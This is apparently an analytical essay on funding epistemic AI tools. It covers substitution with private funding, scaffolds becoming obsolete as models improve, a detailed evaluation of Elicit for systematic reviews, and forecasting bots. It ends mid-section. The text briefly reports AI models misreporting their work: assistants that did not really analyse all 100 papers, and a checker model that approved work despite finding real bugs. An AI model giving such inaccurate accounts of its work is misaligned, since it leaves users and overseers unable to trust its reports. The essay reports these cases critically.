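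These studies mostly treat a dollar of private research as a replacement for a dollar of public research. Howell and several co-authors found that the two had different results when federal funding for American university researchers fell. The researchers became about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but they published less, and their chance of founding a high-tech startup nearly halved. NBER's summary attributes this partly to a shift towards private funders, who have more reason to keep control of the results. If a company takes over fact-checking research that a charity would have done, it may do as much work but publish much less of it. A funder who values open data should therefore not treat the company's work as equivalent to the charity's.

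None of the research described here tests what is probably the most common case in epistemic AI, where a nonprofit builds a finished product and gives it away. I expect more substitution there than in most of these studies, because a startup that wants to charge for its product has to compete with a free one.

Funders could study their own grants as Howell did, by ranking applicants before deciding how many to fund, keeping the rankings, and checking two years later which applicants near the funding cutoff had raised private money. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19% in the share who raised it, they would need roughly 240 funded applicants and 240 rejected ones. The Cosmos Institute had backed a little over 100 truth-seeking projects when it announced its second cohort, so several funders would have to pool their records. Even then, the data would cover only people who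 applied, and would leave out the investor who chose accounting software.

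## How better general models overtake specialised tools

Even if nobody copies the charity's claim checker and no investor changes her plans because of it, the checker can lose its advantage because the general models behind everyone's assistants keep improving. Obsolescence here means that a newer general model does the task as well without the tool. The model may check claims well enough that nobody needs separate software, or it may program well enough that any newsroom can ask for a claim checker and have one the same day.

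### When the model does the task itself

Most scaffolds make up for something a model does badly. If the model can only take in a few pages at a time, the scaffold feeds it forty papers one by one, saves a summary of each, and prompts it to combine the summaries. If the model can't search the web, the scaffold runs the searches and pastes in the results. If the model plans poorly, the scaffold supplies a list of steps.

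Each of these scaffolds helps until a developer trains a model without the weakness it compensates for. After that, the scaffold still takes time and money to run, and it can make the answers worse. For example, if a scaffold gives a model summaries of forty papers that it could have read in full, the model will miss whatever the summaries left out.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could hold at once. Engineers added resets to the scaffold, which cleared that text and started a fresh copy of the model with a written handover note. When they ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the resets were "dead weight." Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the more general point that engineers build scaffolds, also called harnesses,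 on assumptions about what a model can't do, and those assumptions go out of date.

A better general model can also make only part of a tool obsolete. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* describes a scaffold that writes a whole app from a prompt of a few sentences. A planner turned the prompt into a specification, a generator wrote the app one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running app and reported bugs. When Opus 4.6 came out, an engineer tried removing parts of the scaffold. The new model didn't need to work feature by feature, but it built simpler apps without the planner. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the new model did reliably, but it still caught real problems on harder ones.

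A research tool will probably become obsolete in the same uneven way. People with easy questions could move to a general assistant as soon as a new model comes out, while people with hard ones might need the tool for another year. A project can find out which parts of its scaffold still help by removing them one at a time after each major model release. Anthropic's engineer first tried cutting many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was unclear which part had mattered.

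### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that something like this has been happening for 70 years. General AI methods that could use more computing power eventually worked best, by a large margin. Researchers mostly worked as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, and far more of it became available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Forethought gives the example of automated translation, where deep learning made the previous generation of software obsolete.

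Sutton's argument counts against some scaffolds more than others. A list of rules for how an expert reads a medical trial is human knowledge that a better model may not need. But a scaffold can also make a model attempt a problem, test the answer and try again, which is mostly a way of using more computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition in abstract reasoning, calls such loops the defining theme of the year, and some of them ran on commercial models.

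Developers may be able to train the benefits of even a good scaffold into the model itself, and *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes one method. With a minimal scaffold, the models in the study averaged 68.6% across six settings. When a second copy of the same model gave guidance based on a better scaffold, the average rose to 81.1%. The method then trains the model so that it can run in the minimal scaffold again. A charity that publishes an effective scaffold may therefore be showing developers what to train into their models next.

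By 2024, people who build epistemic AI were already worrying that if models improve much faster than scaffolds, the only useful work in the field might be at the large laboratories. Much depends on whether improvements are made in the scaffold or in the model. For example, a model asked to fix a few sentences in a long document might slowly rewrite the whole thing. An outside programmer can solve this by asking only for the changes and applying them with ordinary code, but the model's developer can also solve it by making the model rewrite faster. If developers usually solve such problems soon after outside programmers do, the outside work is useful only briefly.

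### How much scaffolds still add

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where tests show whether an answer works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs in open-source software for a model to fix. The table uses leaderboard scores collected in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). It compares an older model, in the best scaffold either source lists for it, with a newer model in a minimal scaffold.

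| Older model, elaborate scaffold | Newer model, minimal scaffold |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 53.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 52.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 66.4% | Claude 4 Sonnet: 64.9% |
| Claude 4 Opus: 73.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 76.8% |

An elaborate scaffold raised scores about as much as switching to the next model did. The small differences within each row mean little, since scores from ten identical runs on this benchmark can differ by up to 6 points.

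A small project can put a new model into its own scaffold on the day of release, so this comparison does not quite fit its situation. The scaffold's value to users depends on how much it adds to the model alone. OpenHands, one such scaffold, added 13.6 percentage points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic released the two models about three months apart, so the formula gives a half-life of 2.3 months. The other two scaffolds that Hu and colleagues list for both models give 2.4 and 6.3 months. These estimates are crude, with two data points each, but they are much closer to the 3-month row in the earlier table of hours saved than to the 24-month row.

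Some of the decline happened only because the newer model left fewer bugs to fix. The scaffold with the 6.3-month half-life added 10.4 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, or 22% of what the model had failed to fix in the minimal scaffold. With Claude 4 Sonnet it added 7.5 points, or 21% of what that model had failed to fix, so it was about as useful as before on the remaining bugs. For OpenHands, the same share fell from 29% to 16%, which looks more like real obsolescence.

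Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 300 harder bug-fixing tasks. An elaborate open-source scaffold called OpenCode beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Results for DeepSeek's models were less regular. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the mid-strength ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest.

The pattern reversed when the task was to write a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7. The paper suggests that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained their models on directly, while an open-ended job gives a scaffold more to organise. By analogy, a tool that checks whether a cited paper exists may become obsolete sooner than one that helps someone through a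 month-long investigation.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that better scaffolds matter. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the number solved ranged from 10 to 38, depending mainly on the model. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead of the minimal scaffold with another. The paper also cites a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which found that scores did not improve significantly when the model was fixed, while the amount of text the scaffold processed nearly doubled.

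The result suggests that a small project shouldn't expect to gain much by improving a scaffold in an area where many skilled people have already tried. It doesn't show that a model would do as well without a scaffold, because all three were working scaffolds.

Programming may also be a poor guide to epistemic AI. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested models on general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files, which are closer than programming to what a research assistant does. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but found the opposite. At the harder level, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, more than for either of the two weaker Claude models.

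That figure excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Starace ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the scaffolds with a planning stage may have done work the models would normally do themselves. This is one study by one independent researcher, but it is enough reason to doubt that scaffolds always become less useful as models improve.

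### Who can build the best scaffolds

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which is deliberately simple and the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, in a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

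The two scaffolds differ mostly in what they keep from one request to the next. The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes. The other also keeps the model's private reasoning, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% at that setting in the standard scaffold.

OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed a limit. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains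 its models to work with both features and uses them in its own products.

A scaffold could still add 37 points to the score of one of the strongest models available, but the improvement in the model itself was larger. In the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the model with the scaffold's effect as well as its own.

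The developer had an advantage here because it knew how it had trained the model. Outsiders can't read the private reasoning, so they couldn't have written their own version of this memory, but both features are available to them through OpenAI's API. An outside project that follows OpenAI's advice may get much of the benefit. One that sends every company's models the same simple requests, perhaps to make changing supplier easier, may lose a lot of performance on long tasks. Liu and Han cite a related finding that models trained on examples from one scaffold can lose as much as 29 points when moved to another.

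On other tasks, outsiders have matched the developers. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's scaffolds, one of them a very simple loop, with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products. Neither product outperformed METR's scaffolds when run with its company's model. Hu and colleagues, who are mostly at universities, added five components to a minimal scaffold and got about four-fifths of the improvement that Anthropic's Claude Code gave on the program-writing task. The components that helped most were simple file-handling tools and helpers designed for that task. General-purpose helpers made the results worse.

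Some results also favour the developers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark on reproducing published research, found that the companies' scaffolds beat the benchmark's own with the same models. But with either of two models, choosing the best scaffold for each task would have solved every task, so the weaker scaffolds were still useful for some tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) concludes that a scaffold's value depends on both the model and the task, and that for most of the models it tested, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another.

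Small teams therefore still seem able to do useful work, at least on scaffolds. But if a few researchers can get most of the benefit from five components, so can anyone else, which means a good scaffold gives a charity little protection from competitors.

The model may write the scaffold itself. ARC Prize also let Astra run its own code while playing, and Astra wrote a set of tools for each game, including search programs and planners. In a maze game, it first wrote a program for finding its way around, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move.

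### When the tool becomes cheap to rebuild

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a 2026 article by Lukas Finnveden and Owen Cotton-Barratt, considers how this field will change as AI does more of the development work. They say model quality was the main limit on epistemic tools two years earlier, but now the limit is more often a lack of effort. They are fairly confident that several very useful applications could be built with existing models. As AI takes over product design, engineering and experiments, effort will matter less too, and anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could have strong tools quickly. Forethought warned in 2025 that automation might make a charity's early work trivial to replicate once costs fell.

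They also expect computing power to become scarce, which would favour frontier developers, governments and the largest funders. They expect adoption to become scarce too, because people tend to use tools they trust and to trust tools that others use. A mediocre early tool could therefore keep its users after better ones arrive.

The last is a way to tell whether the tool is right. Coding systems improved so much partly because developers can run the code and see if it works. Forecasts can also be scored once the event has happened. But nobody has a comparable test of whether an explanation of a confusing question is correct or only satisfying. A project can pay people to judge, and as everything else gets cheaper, those people become a larger share of the cost. Without good judges, developers might build a very powerful tool that is subtly misleading, and not notice.

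The app-writing experiment at Anthropic fits this description. Given a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, Opus 4.5 on its own produced something that looked reasonable, but the characters didn't respond when the engineer tried to play. The full scaffold cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, apart from a wall that the engineer couldn't jump over. The hard part was checking the work. Claude would find a real bug, conclude that it wasn't serious, and approve the work. A person had to read its reports and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. It is much harder to see that a literature review has left out the most important study than to see that a game character doesn't move.

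The program-writing benchmark that Hu and colleagues used is close to a direct test of copying software. The model can run a finished program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The best combination of model and scaffold scored about 53 out of 100. One copy of jq, a popular data-processing tool, passed 68% of 6,491 tests. The models were open-weight and had limited time and their reasoning turned off, so the best commercial systems may do considerably better. Many epistemic tools are also much simpler than jq. Squaretable took one person a day to build, and a rival wouldn't have to reproduce all its behaviour to replace it.

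Evidence from working programmers suggests that writing more code produces a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose results MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This could be because testing, deciding what to build, and finding users have become the limits. Programmers may also be writing more code for the same features, and some of the extra work may not have been released yet. Still, if downloads don't rise with releases, each new tool gets fewer users on average, including any that a charity makes.

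Companies can also remove some new limits quickly by spending money. Anthropic says that the number of code changes it merges each day grew more than tenfold, and that its system for storing and combining code became the biggest obstacle to development. It built a replacement in five months. A shortage of trust is harder to fix with money, because users have to see a tool be right many times before they have good reason to rely on it, and more programmers can't speed that up.

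A project's counterfactual lead can also be much longer than the time needed to rebuild its code. If a competent person could rebuild the claim checker in a week, the lead would be one week only if somebody wanted to start immediately. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt's claim that useful tools are possible but unbuilt suggests that often nobody does. A tool that is easy to build may go unbuilt for years because nobody with access to newsrooms thought of it, and a charity that built it would deserve credit for most of that time.

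A funder who expects costs to fall might prefer to wait. Suppose a charity has $1 million, and its tool would cost $800,000 to build now or $80,000 in a year. Building now leaves $200,000 for testing the tool and finding users, while waiting leaves $920,000 but means nobody has the tool for a year. Waiting looks better if the project lacks users and testing, and worse if the decisions it hopes to improve will be made during that year. The tenfold fall is invented, and judging by the figures on releases, the cost of finished software seems to have fallen much less than the cost of code. Finnveden and Cotton-Barratt think it may be crucial not to wait until tools are trivially cheap. They also point out that more AI labour may not speed up some work much, such as collecting people's judgements of what a wise decision looks like. A charity could start that work now even if it leaves the engineering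 until later.

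## Research assistants and literature review

Elicit is a good test of these ideas because it has existed for several years and competes directly with the frontier developers' deep research products. Outside researchers have also measured how well it works.

Elicit's main use is in literature reviews. In the strictest kind, the systematic review, reviewers set rules in advance, search several databases, screen every result against the rules, extract the same information from each study that passes, and combine the findings. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) puts the usual time at 6 to 18 months. Medical guidelines depend on these reviews, so faster reviews could help patients sooner, but a review that misses half the evidence could lead to wrong guidance across a health service.

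### From Ought to a company

Ought, the nonprofit where Elicit began, was interested in process supervision, which means judging an AI system by the steps it takes as well as by its final answer. The worry is that a model trained only to produce answers people like may learn to produce answers that merely look right. In October 2023, a few weeks after announcing $9 million in new funding, Elicit named process supervision and better epistemics as its two main contributions to AI safety. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million to expand beyond universities.

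Elicit's product also changed quickly. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun, Stuhlmüller recalled that two years earlier Elicit had mainly searched for and summarised papers. In February 2025 Elicit released a systematic review feature, which took users through a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting and writing. In March or April the company began rebuilding the product around AI agents, which choose their own steps. In retrospect, Byun thought this was perhaps a little early, though it had felt late at the time. Elicit announced its first research agents in December 2025.

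Elicit started replacing the foundations within about two months of releasing its most advanced workflow. It kept the workflow and gave it a major update in May 2026. Byun described the difficulty as a balance, because people making important decisions need the AI to behave predictably, but software that dictates every step may become obsolete as models improve.

### Applying one step to every paper

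Elicit's solution was to design a small programming language. An agent reads the user's request and writes a program in this language, using basic operations such as screening a paper or extracting data from it. A simple program might amount to this:

for each of 3,000 papers: does it report a randomised trial in adults?

for each paper that passes: extract the dose, the number of patients and the result

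The agent chooses the steps and writes them as a program. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls a model for each paper, so the agent can't stop after 40 papers and write a report as if it had read them all. Byun said the aim was to treat paper 9,999 the same way as paper 5.

Stuhlmüller gave an example of the problem this is meant to solve. Elicit's staff asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had read. By his account, Claude and ChatGPT replied that they had not analysed 100 papers. Stuhlmüller, who sells a competing product, called this a "quick anecdotal experiment" and gave no counts, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

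Stuhlmüller also argued more generally that when someone asks whether any published paper refutes a claim, an answer of "no" doesn't show that it is correct. The user has to know where the system looked and whether that search would have found such a paper. He expects general models to keep struggling with questions like this for a while, but said this is hard to predict.

The design ensures that each step runs on every paper, but the model can still get a step wrong. When Lau and Golder told Elicit to exclude studies published before 2015, it let nine through. It also gave two copies of the same paper different scores, accepting one and rejecting the other. They ran these tests in February and March 2025, before the rebuild, but running a step the same way 10,000 times doesn't by itself make the answers consistent.

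Byun said no other model could offer the same guarantee, but that may not last. In the same interview, Stuhlmüller said Anthropic had recently launched a workflows feature that seemed to have similar properties, though he hadn't followed it closely.

### Elicit's own tests

In March 2025, Elicit published a comparison of its automated reports with those of five rivals. It paid 17 researchers, mostly from the social and health sciences, to ask questions in their own fields and grade the resulting reports. None was an active Elicit user when recruited. They graded 29 reports from Elicit and 120 from the other tools.

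Elicit averaged 7.3 out of 10 for overall quality. Undermind, another specialised tool for searching papers, got 6.8, and ChatGPT's Deep Research got 6.1. Ai2 Scholar QA, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, got 5.4, followed by Perplexity at 4.6 and Google's Gemini at 3.9. The researchers also estimated how many hours each tool would save them on a systematic review. The median estimate was 16 hours for Elicit, 12 for Undermind and 6 for ChatGPT.

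The answers differed much less in quality. Elicit scored 4.3 for the accuracy of its main answer, and ChatGPT and Undermind both scored 4.0. Most differences on the main answer were not statistically significant, especially those between Elicit and ChatGPT. When the researchers checked the five most important claims in each report, Elicit scored 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, and ChatGPT and Ai2's tool both scored 4.2. Undermind scored slightly higher than Elicit on how well the cited papers supported those claims.

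The estimates of time saved are also weak evidence. They ranged from zero to 960 hours, and nobody timed the researchers doing a review. METR's work with programmers suggests that people can be quite bad at judging how much time AI saves them. Elicit also used the same researchers for several rounds, and seeing its reports improve with each version may have made them more generous.

The researchers' comments better explain why people might prefer Elicit. Several liked being able to see the exact passage behind a claim and change which papers the tool included. One complained that ChatGPT's references led only to a website's general address. These advantages are useful, but a large company could copy most of them.

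Elicit's second big test was of systematic reviews. In May 2026 Elicit announced results "across 994 Cochrane reviews". Cochrane is an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, give the same results in an abstract for a conference in November 2026. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and four for Pfizer. Their breakdown shows that most of the reviews tested only the search:

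| Stage | Cochrane reviews used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 888 | Found 95.0% of the studies in the published review |
| Screening abstracts | 108 | Kept 96.9% of relevant papers, rejected 92.5% of irrelevant ones |
| Screening full papers | 74 | Kept 99.5% of relevant papers, rejected 70.1% of irrelevant ones |
| Extracting data | 28 | 95.6% accurate |

For comparison, Elicit says that two human reviewers working together keep 98% of relevant abstracts and reject 69% of irrelevant ones. If that is right, Elicit misses slightly more relevant papers than two reviewers do but lets through far fewer irrelevant ones.

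How useful this is depends on how rare the relevant papers are. About 15% of the abstracts in Elicit's screening test were relevant. The share was about 1% in one of the reviews that Lau and Golder studied, on programmes to increase physical activity, where the original team screened 4,868 records to find 50 relevant papers. At the rates in the table, Elicit would keep about 48 of those 50, along with 361 irrelevant papers. Screening the full papers would keep the same 48 and reduce the irrelevant ones to about 108. Someone would still have to sort through the remaining 156 or so, about 3% of the original records.

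The search result is harder to interpret because Tang and colleagues don't say how many papers Elicit could return for each question. A search that returns 10,000 papers will find more of the right ones than a search that returns 500. They also counted only studies with a digital identifier, which are probably easier to find.

### What outsiders found

Lau and Golder compared Elicit with four finished reviews, two by Cochrane and two by a team that included Golder. The reviews covered vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant.

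On average, Elicit found and kept 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 94.5%. Elicit's share ranged from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The usual minimum for a systematic review is 90%. Most of the missing studies were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched, so the main problem was probably the search rather than a lack of access.

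Elicit did better on precision. On average, 41.8% of the papers it accepted belonged in the review, compared with 7.55% of the records that the original teams screened. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Lau and Golder concluded that it was useful for a first look at a subject or as an addition to a normal search, but not as a replacement for a normal search.

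The 39.5% is lower than the 95% in Elicit's later test partly because it covers searching and screening together. The search alone found about 54% of the papers included in the four reviews, which is still far below 95%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real improvement, since the tests were more than a year apart and Elicit had found only 3 of 17 papers in an earlier study, from April 2023. The limit of 500 results and the choice of reviews may explain some of the rest. An outside team would have to repeat Lau and Golder's test on the current version to find out how much Elicit has improved.

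The evidence on data extraction is mixed. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared the version of Elicit available in August and September 2024 with trained reviewers on seven kinds of information from 20 trials. Elicit's answer was wrong or different in 4.3% of cases and left out something important in 45.7%. In the rest, it matched the reviewers' answer or gave more detail.

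Elicit was excellent at describing how a study was designed, but its answers about the treatment's effect were incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials. Most readers of a medical review care most about that effect. Elicit's own 2026 extraction test covered methods, participants and interventions, but not results, so the 95.6% figure is little evidence of how the tool performs on what was its weakest point in 2024.

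Two other studies tested Elicit against rival AI tools. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues gave Elicit and ChatGPT the same extraction work. Both scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on the study's three measures, and about 4% of the extracted data was invented. The paper suggests choosing between them based on the review's needs and the team's preferences.

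*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search*, a study of glaucoma reviews, reported less favorable results for Elicit. It found that 51.4% of Elicit's answers were accurate, compared with 60.3% for ChatPDF, a simple chatbot for asking questions about a document. Elicit gave slightly fewer wrong answers than ChatPDF but left more questions unanswered.

So the independent evidence shows no clear advantage for Elicit in reading a single paper, which isn't surprising because Elicit uses the large companies' models to do the reading. Any advantage is more likely to come from finding papers, handling thousands of them, and keeping a record that someone else can check. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which is about health economics, says general chatbots often lack the features that reviewers need for this work.

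Specialised software doesn't always solve the problem either. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) asked GPT-5 and ASReviewLab, a program built for screening, to rank abstracts by how likely they were to belong in Cochrane reviews. Some papers that belonged were ranked low, so people still had to read every abstract.

Few studies compare these tools directly. Harasgama (2026) reviewed research on automating evidence reviews and found none that compared different AI approaches at particular stages. A presentation published by the National Academies describes a trial that would help. Researchers would randomly assign AI tools to tasks from 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and compare partly and fully automated work with the usual method. They would also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the answers changed.

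### What Elicit changed

Elicit may have given people useful features early. Researchers were testing it in April 2023, almost two years before Elicit compared itself with the deep research products of OpenAI and Google. But other specialised tools, such as Consensus and Scite, were also available by the time of that comparison. Some of Elicit's users would presumably have found one of them, so its lead was probably shorter than two years. The early version was also poor at finding all the relevant papers, though that matters less to a student who needs five good ones than to a team writing a medical guideline.

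Elicit had hardly any lead in automated reports. It launched them on 26 February 2025, and when it published its comparison on 4 March, three well-known rivals were already on the market.

The estimates of hours saved show roughly what the reports added at the time. They are measured against doing the work by hand, so the 16 hours for Elicit overstate its contribution. Someone who would otherwise have used Undermind gained about 4 hours per review, and someone who would have used ChatGPT gained about 10. If 60% of Elicit's users would have chosen Undermind and the rest ChatGPT, the average gain was 6.4 hours. The 60% is invented, but any split between these two gives an average between 4 and 10 hours.

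These numbers are now 19 months old. If Elicit had not improved and its 10-hour advantage over ChatGPT had halved every six months, only about one hour would be left. But Elicit has since added clinical trial records and keyword searches that others can repeat exactly, and raised the limit per review to 40,000 papers, from the 500 that Lau and Golder had. The general assistants have changed at least as much. The version of ChatGPT in that test ran on o3-mini, a model that is now several generations old.

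Elicit probably has a better claim to have improved the process. A user can see why it rejected a paper and click through to the passage behind an extracted number. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review concerning people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract data from its papers, and one of three reviewers then checked each entry. Links to the source make such checking much quicker. They don't help with papers that the search never found, and Lau and Golder thought Elicit's choice of 500 papers was less transparent than an ordinary database search. Elicit added keyword searches in October 2025, which address at least part of that complaint.

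Elicit can also choose among the large companies' models. Stuhlmüller recalled a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, but the evidence directly supported a larger share of Gemini's claims. He said users mostly pay Elicit to work out which model is good at which task. This advantage may be fairly lasting, since Anthropic has little reason to send its customers' work to Google. But it only matters while the models differ, and Stuhlmüller said he keeps being shocked by how similar they are becoming.

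Ai2 runs Semantic Scholar, the free index that Elicit was searching when Lau and Golder tested it. Improving the index could help every tool that uses it, including commercial ones. Ai2 also makes Scholar QA, which scored well below Elicit on overall quality. Scholar QA's users could move to a rival if it disappeared, but if Ai2 stopped running Semantic Scholar, the tools that rely on it would need another index.

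Finally, Elicit may have reached people whom the large companies would have served badly, such as those doing full systematic reviews. They need to process thousands of papers and account for every exclusion, which most buyers of a general assistant will never need to do. Academics as a whole are still Elicit's largest group of users, but they are a weaker example because many of them now have general assistants that can write a cited report.

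### Selling to drug companies

Elicit's newest customers are drug companies. According to the podcast's introduction, it works with seven of the top 20 life science companies. Their biologists use it to look for drug targets and past experiments, and their commercial teams use it to justify a drug's price to regulators and insurers. In April 2026 Elicit said it had held more than 500 conversations with top drug companies and outside advisers. In August it released a benchmark of decisions in drug development, and its own agent ranked first.

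Without Elicit, these customers would often hire people rather than use a chatbot. Byun said that Elicit mostly replaces spending on outside services. Its impact on drug research could therefore be larger than a comparison with ChatGPT suggests, because a review that took consultants months may now take days. But rivals also want these well-paying customers, so if Elicit closed, its pharmaceutical customers would probably be among the first to find a replacement.

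It is less clear how helping with drug launches relates to a catastrophe from AI. Better medicines are good in themselves, but few people would start a safety project to help with drug pricing. When asked at the end of the interview whether society's reasoning was good enough for what is coming, Stuhlmüller said the decisions of governments and large AI projects will matter most. He thinks "the game is still open" there, and that AI could make people's reasoning worse because developers train models to be persuasive and to look good.

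Neither founder was asked directly how the pharmaceutical work serves that goal. Stuhlmüller came closest to addressing it when he said that a company that simply increases its user numbers will probably fail to affect the quality of reasoning in the short time available, so it has to plan carefully. In that remark he recognised the danger of commercial drift, in which a company keeps its mission statement while its customers gradually decide what it builds. He didn't say there how Elicit would notice the drift or what it would give up to prevent it.

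There are some decent arguments for the work. Drug companies face regulators who will challenge weak evidence, so they have a reason to pay for careful reasoning when most users would settle for a good-looking report. In February 2024 Elicit argued that making AI safer can sometimes be profitable, and this may be an example. The methods could also be useful outside drug development. Stuhlmüller says that today's AI models are too easily swayed. A model might put the chance that a clinical trial fails at 30%, then revise that estimate after almost any objection. Elicit is working on explicit models of a subject, such as causal diagrams or spreadsheets, that people can inspect and that keep the AI's answers consistent. He says this is still an unsolved research problem. But if it works for drug trials, it could also help a government official weigh conflicting evidence about the risks of an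 AI system.

Becoming a company also changed what Elicit takes from the safety field. Most of the $31 million it raised in the two rounds would probably have gone to other startups, not to safety charities, so the field's larger loss is the time of any staff who would otherwise have done safety research.

The methods will transfer only if somebody applies them outside medicine. The general parts of the product, such as the language for running steps over many documents, would work as well on AI policy papers as on clinical trials, but the parts built around drug pricing and medical reporting rules would not. In its May 2026 announcement, Elicit listed policy among the fields it serves and quoted a reviewer who had covered more than 100 studies in a day for a policy brief. One quotation is very little evidence about how often officials use the tool or whether it changes their decisions.

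A donor who cares about AI risk could, for example, pay for a few government teams working on AI to use Elicit, and compare their reports with those of similar teams using a general assistant. Elicit's investors have good reason to pay for the next feature that drug companies want, but much less reason to pay for such a comparison.

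## Forecasting systems

Forecasts are easier to check than literature reviews, so they give unusually good evidence of how much outside builders add to a general model. An outside project could build a forecaster, build a way to score forecasters, or get forecasts to decision-makers. Outsiders have done very well at building forecasters, but so many now build them that one more would probably change little.

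### How a system makes a forecast

Most systems find recent news about a question, give it to a general model, ask for a probability several times, and combine the answers. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used a service that supplied summaries of 30 news articles per question, going back up to 60 days. Each model made five forecasts without access to its earlier ones, and Lu took their average or median.

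The prompt can be short. Metaculus runs its own bots on nearly identical prompts to compare the models behind them. The version it published has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could turn out to be yes. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

Custom scaffolds add steps to this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one example, Cassi AI's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Some builders also correct for a bot's past errors. If events it forecast at 90% have happened only 80% of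 the time, the software can move its future 90% forecasts towards 80%.

Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's system for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of the problem. After five minutes it put the chance at 7%, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and 50 years of vaccine research have failed.

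Nobody can check that answer until 2040. For questions with earlier answers, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of a 90% chance of rain, the two possible scores are:

it rains: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

it stays dry: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so one confident mistake costs more than three answers of "I don't know."

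*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) was an influential early test. According to Lu, GPT-4 scored around 0.20 in it, a little better than answering 50% every time, and the human crowd scored 0.149. A year later, Lu tested OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.135. The questions were different, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Expert forecasters still did significantly better than o3.

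### The best bots and the best people

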